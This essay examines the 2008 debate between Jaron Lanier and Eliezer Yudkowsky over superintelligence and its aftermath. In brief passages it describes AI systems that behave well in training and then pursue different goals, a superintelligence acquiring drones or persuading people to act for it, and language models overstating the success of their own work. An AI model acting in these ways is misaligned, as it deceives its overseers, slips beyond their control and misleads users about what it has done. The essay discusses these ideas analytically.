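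Yudkowsky also argued that nobody can predict what such a machine would do by imagining themselves in its place. Artists for old science fiction magazines drew bug-eyed aliens carrying off women, without considering that an insect from another planet would have no reason to find a woman attractive. He cited experiments by Barrett and Keil in which people said that God could attend to many things at once, then retold stories as though God attended to things one at a time. A separate group made the same mistake, less strongly, about an imaginary superintelligent computer called Uncomp. Human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and Yudkowsky thought two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

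An honest mistake is then enough to cause the catastrophe. Researchers build a powerful system out of parts that work, without understanding the whole, and wrongly believe that it will be friendly. Yudkowsky didn't claim that every AI would be hostile. He compared the proper task to building a bridge. An engineer can't say whether an arbitrary heap of steel will carry 30 tons, but can choose a design that will.

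Yudkowsky's argument requires a system that can find effective ways to bring about some result, and a result that is bad for people. The system doesn't have to feel anything. His standard example of a powerful designer without a mind was natural selection, which produced eyes and wings while experiencing nothing. He later split the argument into numbered statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. Caplan (2016) quotes the example of a paperclip-maximising machine that doesn't hate you but could turn your atoms into paperclips. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found some of the other wording too full of jargon to judge.

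The argument also needs no date. Lanier's manifesto had put the great change in about 2020, but even Kurzweil complained that this misstated his view. He expected a $1,000 computer to have the raw capacity of a brain by 2020, the software by about 2030, and the Singularity in perhaps 2040 or 2050. Yudkowsky doubted the earlier estimates too. In a 2007 radio appearance, summarised in Coast to Coast AM's *Artificial Intelligence & The Singularity*, he was sceptical of forecasts of powerful AI between 2020 and 2030 because researchers didn't understand the human mind well enough. (The same summary has him expecting AIs to be ethical and self-aware. That sits badly with the chapter, unless he meant the ones that people build properly.)

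One can doubt the explosion without disputing any of this. Less than two weeks after the diavlog, Robin Hanson opened a long debate with Yudkowsky, since published as a collection. In his first post, he pointed out that some companies make tools for improving tools, and that such relations can run in a circle. Ordinary economies are full of feedback loops and haven't exploded, so Yudkowsky had to explain why a loop inside one AI would run so much faster.

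### Whether Lanier's doubts reach that far

Lanier had already granted in his zombie essay that physics alone accounts for what brains do, including how Einstein produced his theories. So even if Lanier was right that no machine will ever have an experience, a machine that produced equally good theories would not contradict anything he believed about consciousness. Kurzweil agreed that no instrument could detect subjective experience and called consciousness the most important ontological question, but he still expected the Singularity. Lanier asked readers to judge his doubts about the coming upheaval separately from his views on the other five beliefs.

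The harm done by believing in AI has even less bearing on whether superintelligence is possible. Lanier wrote that he was arguing for the "pragmatic advantage" of an anti-AI belief, which is a reason to adopt the belief but not evidence that it is true. According to *Future Salon speakers Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky square off* (Reetz, 2009), he said in the diavlog that the wish to escape death, together with faith in self-improving machines, had left his opponents unable to do objective engineering. He may have been right, but alchemists also badly wanted gold and fooled themselves about how to get it, and physicists have since made tiny amounts of it from other metals. A strong motive is a reason to check an argument more carefully, especially where data are scarce. Yudkowsky gave the same advice in his chapter, warning that many biases grow stronger when information is sparse.

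One commenter thought that the two men were answering different questions. Yudkowsky heard the word "religious" as a claim that one of his beliefs was false, and wanted to know which. The commenter took Lanier to mean that a person who tackles a question where perhaps half the premises are facts ends up reasoning as religious people do, rather than that any particular belief was false. On this view, science works best with one unknown and plenty of knowns, and knowledge has to grow outwards from what is already known.

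This is a kinder reading of Lanier than most viewers gave, and it contains a real warning. Five independent premises that are each 80% likely have only about a 33% chance of all being true. But a one-in-three chance of catastrophe would still be alarming, and if the subject is too uncertain for Yudkowsky to forecast, the same objection applies to Lanier. Lanier had written that, if past progress in software was any guide, computers "will do no such thing" as become superintelligent engineers, and had predicted a "planet of helpdesks" instead. Yudkowsky erred in the other direction when he wrote that the lack of statistics made AI *more* worrying, because not knowing the size of a risk removes a reason to feel safe but doesn't make the risk larger.

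### Two kinds of humanist

At the end of the surviving excerpt, Lanier says that humanism makes for clearer-headed scientists than "Hard AI religion" does, and Yudkowsky replies that of course he considers himself a humanist.

For Lanier, humanism meant keeping people in a different category from machines. In the manifesto he imagined each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around whatever deserves rights and respect. He left computers outside his own circle and admitted that this choice ultimately rested on faith. He also held people responsible for whatever technology does, and saw "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility". Yudkowsky's humanism was about what happens to people, including whether they fall ill, die or go extinct. One viewer said that Yudkowsky kept the values of traditional humanism but dropped its metaphysics, and suspected that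 the two men were mostly arguing over who could claim the word "humanism".

The disagreement also affects what engineers should build. The essay that transcribed the excerpt connects Lanier's humanism with Doug Engelbart, the computing pioneer who wanted machines to augment human intellect without replacing it. If a program found a cure for AIDS with no human help, Yudkowsky would count that as a triumph for humanism because patients would live. A follower of Engelbart might be glad for the patients and still think that engineers should have built something else.

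Yudkowsky and Lanier were closer on responsibility than they sounded, since both wanted engineers to understand what they were making. In Yudkowsky's scenario, too, people cause the disaster, by building something they don't understand. Lanier complained that many AI practitioners hoped software would evolve and had almost stopped caring how it worked, and he asked whether they were ready to abandon the humanist belief in understanding.

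### AI systems since 2008

Engineers now train their most capable AI systems instead of writing rules for them. They adjust the numbers in a huge neural network until its answers improve, and they only partly understand the result. This undercuts Lanier's demand for someone who could write the first program, at least if writing means spelling out how to think. Kurzweil came closer by relying on self-organising methods, but his map of the brain turned out to be unnecessary. Yudkowsky had compared an early faith in neural networks trained this way to alchemy, and thought smarter-than-human AI would require a better understanding of the mind. The method has gone further without that understanding than he expected, but his warning about working systems that nobody deeply understands describes today's AI well.

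In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real human. They chose Llama 3.1 with the same instructions 56% of the time, ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23%, and GPT-4o 21%. Lanier had predicted that a program would win the annual Turing test prize within years, but these results count against his explanation that judges lower themselves, since that should have helped ELIZA as well. He could fairly answer that five minutes of typing is already a limited way to meet a person. The results don't undermine his point about credit ratings, which concerned people who change their behaviour to suit a program, whereas these judges were trying to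 detect one.

Programmers also now routinely ask language models to write code from a description in ordinary English. This counts against Lanier's "planet of helpdesks", where looking after software would take up almost everyone's working life. But more code is not necessarily better code, and Lanier, who complained of bloated software, would be unlikely to see it as progress. The change does not affect his claim about responsibility, since people still decide what to ask for and whether to use the result.

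An intelligence explosion would require machines that find better ways to build machines, and a program can write good code to order without being able to do that. Language models' reports on their own work also sometimes overstate its success. A reader who takes such a report on trust makes the software look smarter than it is, as Lanier accused borrowers of doing.

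## How viewers judged the exchange and what the two men said afterwards

Most viewers who commented under Yudkowsky's announcement thought Lanier had done badly, though a minority thought Yudkowsky had lost. The majority's view is weak evidence that Lanier did badly, because the announcement appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, whose audience was largely Yudkowsky's own.

### Laughter and expertise

The most common complaint was that Lanier didn't give reasons. One viewer said that Lanier answered question after question by laughing at how naive his opponents were. Another, twenty minutes in, wished Lanier's connection would drop so that Yudkowsky could continue alone. Several disliked Lanier's reminders that he had built working algorithms.

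The complaint about expertise was fair on the most important question. Someone who has written face-recognition software deserves some trust about how hard it is to write, but the experience gives him no special authority on whether anyone can explain consciousness.

Two of the critics are more persuasive than the rest because they hadn't started out on Yudkowsky's side. One had come over from Bloggingheads.tv expecting to sympathise with Lanier, and found his reasoning circular. The other had always found AI and Singularity enthusiasts off-putting, and said that Lanier's failure to defend himself had made him more sympathetic to them. (That is an odd reason to change one's mind about AI, since a good position can have a poor advocate.)

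A commenter called Lake compared Lanier to the philosopher Richard Rorty, who preferred to make big theories look pointless rather than refute them. Lake objected that nobody can do much to help someone whose sense of what is silly is miscalibrated. Lake added that if such debates are worthless, it is sensible to stay away, "as opposed to turning up and chuckling through them".

Other viewers criticized Yudkowsky. One told him that his logic had reached its limits against a man of Lanier's breadth, and dismissed as an excuse his remark that he had been too reluctant to interrupt. Another said that Yudkowsky lacked the mathematics to argue with Lanier, and that believing in superhuman AI without evidence was close to religious fanaticism. Neither cited a particular exchange that Yudkowsky had lost.

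The commenter frelkins, who had met Lanier more than a decade earlier and admitted to liking him, gave the fullest defence of his conduct. According to frelkins, Lanier realised early that he and Yudkowsky didn't share enough premises to debate, and he laughed out of frustrated politeness. He kept saying that they *could* have a conversation about this or that, as if he didn't expect to have one. Another commenter replied that the two must have shared some premises or they couldn't have communicated at all, and that they should have started from those and worked forward to where they disagreed. That was good advice, and Yudkowsky's questions were arguably an attempt to do this. Lanier could reasonably answer that he had tried it for decades with other people.

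frelkins then asked why neither man had moved, and why the viewers hadn't either. The question alluded to a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann that Robin Hanson often discussed. Suppose two people start from the same probabilities and update them correctly on what they learn. If each one's current estimate is common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 80% and hears a friend say 30% should suspect that the friend has seen a forecast, and adjust. On that reasoning Yudkowsky's readers should all have moved some way towards Lanier. But the theorem requires a shared starting point, which frelkins had just said was missing.

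Yvain, who made the category-error argument about North Dakota, was disappointed too. He had kept waiting for Yudkowsky to refute Lanier's whole case. On reflection, he wondered whether Lanier had been using "intelligent" to mean "conscious". Lanier had said that whether a computer can be intelligent makes no difference and isn't worth discussing. That is plainly false in the usual sense of "intelligent", but if Lanier meant "conscious", it's a defensible view about what engineers should spend their time on.

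### Two bloggers and no reviews

Few people outside that audience seem to have written about the episode. Web searches turn up no newspaper or magazine coverage, though search engines miss much from 2008. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence*, a post that linked to the video the next day, urged everyone to watch it, including people with no interest in technology or philosophy. The writer singled out Yudkowsky's thoughts on what AI would mean for humanity and offered no opinion of Lanier's. The writer was already convinced that human-level machines were possible, reasoning that people make them all the time, with "nine months of incubation" and a couple of decades of schooling.

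In *Future Salon speakers Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky square off* (March 2009), Randall Reetz was harder on both men. He respected them and thought the video could be the basis of a graduate thesis, but found it as "herky-jerky" as an old Japanese monster film. He compared it to a Baptist minister and a Catholic priest each insisting he was the atheist. He described Lanier as a bright priest who couldn't stop doing science in the basement, and Yudkowsky as a scientist who couldn't help wanting to build a God.

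Reetz thought Lanier was by far the more religious of the two, because Lanier made consciousness something special to people or to living things. Yudkowsky did say so, when he told Lanier that "you're not allowed to explain it to me" is religion, but Reetz thought he hadn't, and couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had missed the chance or been too nice to take it.

Reetz wasn't neutral either, because he had a third position to defend. In a separate post he argued that nobody can design an intelligent system from the top down, and he likened fear of hostile AI to fear of ghosts and vampires. He expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to see that it does better in a richer, more complex world, and so to keep people happy as collaborators. He wrote that he might love being the slave of such an inventive master. Yudkowsky would have asked why the machine should need people for its complexity,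 rather than something else it could make from the same materials.

### A test for cybernetic totalism

In 2019 the economist Glen Weyl attacked technocracy, meaning rule by experts who design systems without involving the people affected, and in 2021 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed his argument. Weyl often writes with Lanier and has called him one of his heroes. Alexander once described himself as an "embarrassing fanboy" of Yudkowsky, but in 2008, under the name Yvain, he had been Lanier's most careful defender.

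*It's like poetry, they rhyme*, the LessWrong post that preserves the excerpt from the video, presents Yudkowsky's dispute with Lanier and Alexander's with Weyl as versions of the same dispute. In both, one side accuses the other of lacking humanism, and the accused reply that they are humanists. Alexander told Weyl that he would never deny a patient's report of a side effect, but might doubt the patient's theory of what caused it. Weyl asked Alexander whether he really saw no difference between Engelbart, who wanted computers to augment people, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but admitted that he couldn't yet define the difference precisely.

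The post proposes defining cybernetic totalism with a test loosely modelled on psychiatrists' checklists. A score of 2 or more leads to a diagnosis. "Campus imperialism" is Lanier's phrase for the belief, among people in one discipline, that their view of the world contains all the others.

| Criterion | Points | Yudkowsky | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in the Singularity or something like it | +1 | 0 | 0 |
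| Shows unchecked campus imperialism | +1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Spends at least half his time on autonomous machines | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spends at least half his time on augmenting human intellect | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | 0 or 1 | −1 or 0 |

Neither man reaches the threshold even on the harsher scoring, while Kurzweil gets 3. The post's author admitted to being biased, and Yudkowsky's result depends on some generous choices. His score is reduced for spending half his time on AI and half on augmenting human intellect, which works only if he splits his time exactly or the same hours count twice. Without that deduction, his harsher score is 2. He also gets 0 for the Singularity, partly because of his 2016 interview with Horgan, although he had given up only the word and not the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 2008 he worked for an institute with "Singularity" in its name. Adding that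 point alone would bring his harsher total to 2 at the time he spoke to Lanier.

A test like this can at most show how closely someone fits a type Lanier disliked, not that the person is wrong, since superintelligence might be coming even if everyone who expects it scores 3. Readers also disputed the fourth criterion. One pointed out that LessWrong, whose software the rationalists had built for reasoned debate, is a tool for thinking. Another said that no firm rule separates a "bicycle for the mind", Steve Jobs's phrase for a computer that extends its user's abilities, from a machine that replaces them.

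### Lanier: from bad software to unpaid authors

It is unclear whether either man has publicly discussed the conversation since Yudkowsky's note on the day of its release, though both have said a great deal about its subjects.

In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), Lanier still wrote about cybernetic totalists, now also called "digital Maoists", but he now included Linux developers, the Creative Commons movement and the designers of social websites. He still compared them to a religion. He wrote that, like the early Freudians and Marxists, they claimed a basis in science and then invented their own fantasies, with the Singularity as their end of the world. Despite these labels, he described the members as his lifelong friends, mentors and students. The computer scientists he praised as humanists included Terry Winograd and Brian Cantwell Smith, whose work commenters in 2008 had recommended to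 Yudkowsky for a better version of Lanier's case.

Lanier's main complaint had changed, though. In 2000 he argued that AI thinking harmed people who were stuck with software that guessed what they wanted. By 2010 he was more concerned about the harm to people when websites chopped their work into anonymous fragments and presented it as if it had "fallen from the sky".

Lanier applied this complaint to AI in "The Myth of AI", a 2014 conversation for Edge. His example was automatic translation, which looks like the work of a machine that knows languages but depends on an enormous number of translations by people. Because languages keep changing, the companies constantly need new examples, yet the translators get neither pay nor credit and have less work than before. He also argued that if someone releases a swarm of killer drones, the danger lies in the drones, however clever the program steering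 them. This is sound advice about drones, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry that a clever enough program could acquire drones itself, or persuade people to act for it, without anyone having meant to arm it.

By 2023, when he wrote "There Is No A.I." for the *New Yorker*, Lanier had a full alternative. He described a language model as a new way for people to collaborate, made by mashing up what they have written. He proposed "data dignity", under which a system would trace the people whose work mattered most to a particular result, then credit and perhaps pay them. If someone asked for a cartoon of talking cats in the style of an oil painting, a few painters and animators might be paid. Tracing their contributions is difficult because training blends millions of examples into the same set of numbers.

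Some coverage from 2023 makes Lanier sound unworried. Semafor's *Bottom Line* summed up his view as "Humanity has nothing to fear", in contrast to the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who considers AI an existential risk. But Lanier told the journalist Florence Read that people could use the new technology to destroy themselves, and Futurism quoted him as saying that cheaper, faster fake news might lead to extinction. These remarks are consistent if he means that people would cause the destruction. He told Read that calling AI an alien intelligence "reduces our choices" and tends to paralyse people. He even saw a benefit in software that guesses, because he thought a chatbot's varied answers return some choice and discernment to the person using it.

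Lanier has kept to this position since. The neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025) talked to him about data dignity and how creative people will make a living in *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?*, an episode of Eagleman's podcast. Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative* describes Lanier's proposal as an alternative to both mass unemployment and government handouts, in which people are paid for new kinds of creative work because AI needs it. The plan assumes that AI will keep needing this work. If machines came to produce better material than people do, there would be much less to pay for, so the plan depends on the question about superintelligence that Lanier has always wanted to set aside.

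"Made of people" also describes some systems better than others. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, was given the rules of chess but no human games. It learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. People wrote the rules and built the program, so Lanier can still hold them responsible for it, but AlphaZero did not mash up the moves of human players.

In May 2026, Pangambam (2026) published a transcript of Lanier's conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson in *StarTalk*, under a title describing AI as really just people. Lanier is now Microsoft's "Prime Unifying Scientist", a title that forms the acronym OCTOPUS when combined with the name of his office. He said his agreement with the company encourages him to criticise it. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, judged that Lanier's ideas had grown more prescient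 with age.

Lanier's newest reported remarks, from around the start of November, are in a Taiwanese digest of foreign news, 商傳媒's *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026). He questioned treating chatbots as a new species and doubted the promise that AI will bring great abundance. He also warned that the industry was "addicted to addiction" and might repeat the mistakes of social media, and he suggested developing chatbots that don't hook their users. This is close to his old complaint about Clippy. He still thinks designers who imagine they are making a creature will neglect the person using it, but he now expects people to like the product too much.

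Jaron Lanier doesn't seem to have given up his views on consciousness either. His website lists a 2020 appearance on the television series *Closer To Truth* titled "Can Dualism Explain Consciousness?"

### Yudkowsky: from building it safely to not building it

In the years after the diavlog, Yudkowsky worked on the part of his case that Lanier had barely touched. Hanson and Yudkowsky explain in the introductory pages of their collected debate that it includes the blog posts that began that November, a live rematch from 2011 and a technical report from 2013. In the report, Yudkowsky tried to work out how much extra ability a mind gains by reinvesting its ability in itself. He argued partly from human evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, and natural selection wouldn't have kept enlarging those of our ancestors if each addition had brought much less benefit than the last. That suggests that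 returns to intelligence didn't fall sharply over that range, though a program rewriting its own code is a very different case.

Yudkowsky has changed his view most on what people should do. In 2008 his institute hoped to build a friendly superintelligence, a task he compared to designing a bridge that holds. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods or understanding. When engineers train a system they don't fully understand, they have no design to check as they would for a bridge.

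Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training for a goal doesn't reliably produce a mind with that goal. They give the example of people's taste for sugar, which natural selection favored because sugar supplied energy. Once people understood chemistry, they invented sweeteners that supply almost none, which would have been hard to predict from watching early humans eat fruit. In the same way, an AI might behave well throughout training and pursue something quite different once it had more options. The example shows that this mismatch can happen, but not that it must be fatal. For that, they rely on the older argument that a superintelligence with almost any other aim would have better uses for the world than keeping people alive.

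They want an international treaty to halt the work and suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with Lanier's claim that talk of an alien intelligence paralyses people, because Yudkowsky talks about AI that way and asks governments to do far more than Lanier does.

Yudkowsky still holds much of his 2008 position. He thinks a machine can be dangerous without having feelings, and he declines to say when one will arrive because he considers the outcome easier to predict than the date. He no longer hopes that his own side will build such a machine first. He still takes part in debates, including one on YouTube in 2026 against a pseudonymous opponent who kept telling the audience to "ask your clanker" ("clanker" is slang for a chatbot). One listener had Claude check the facts.
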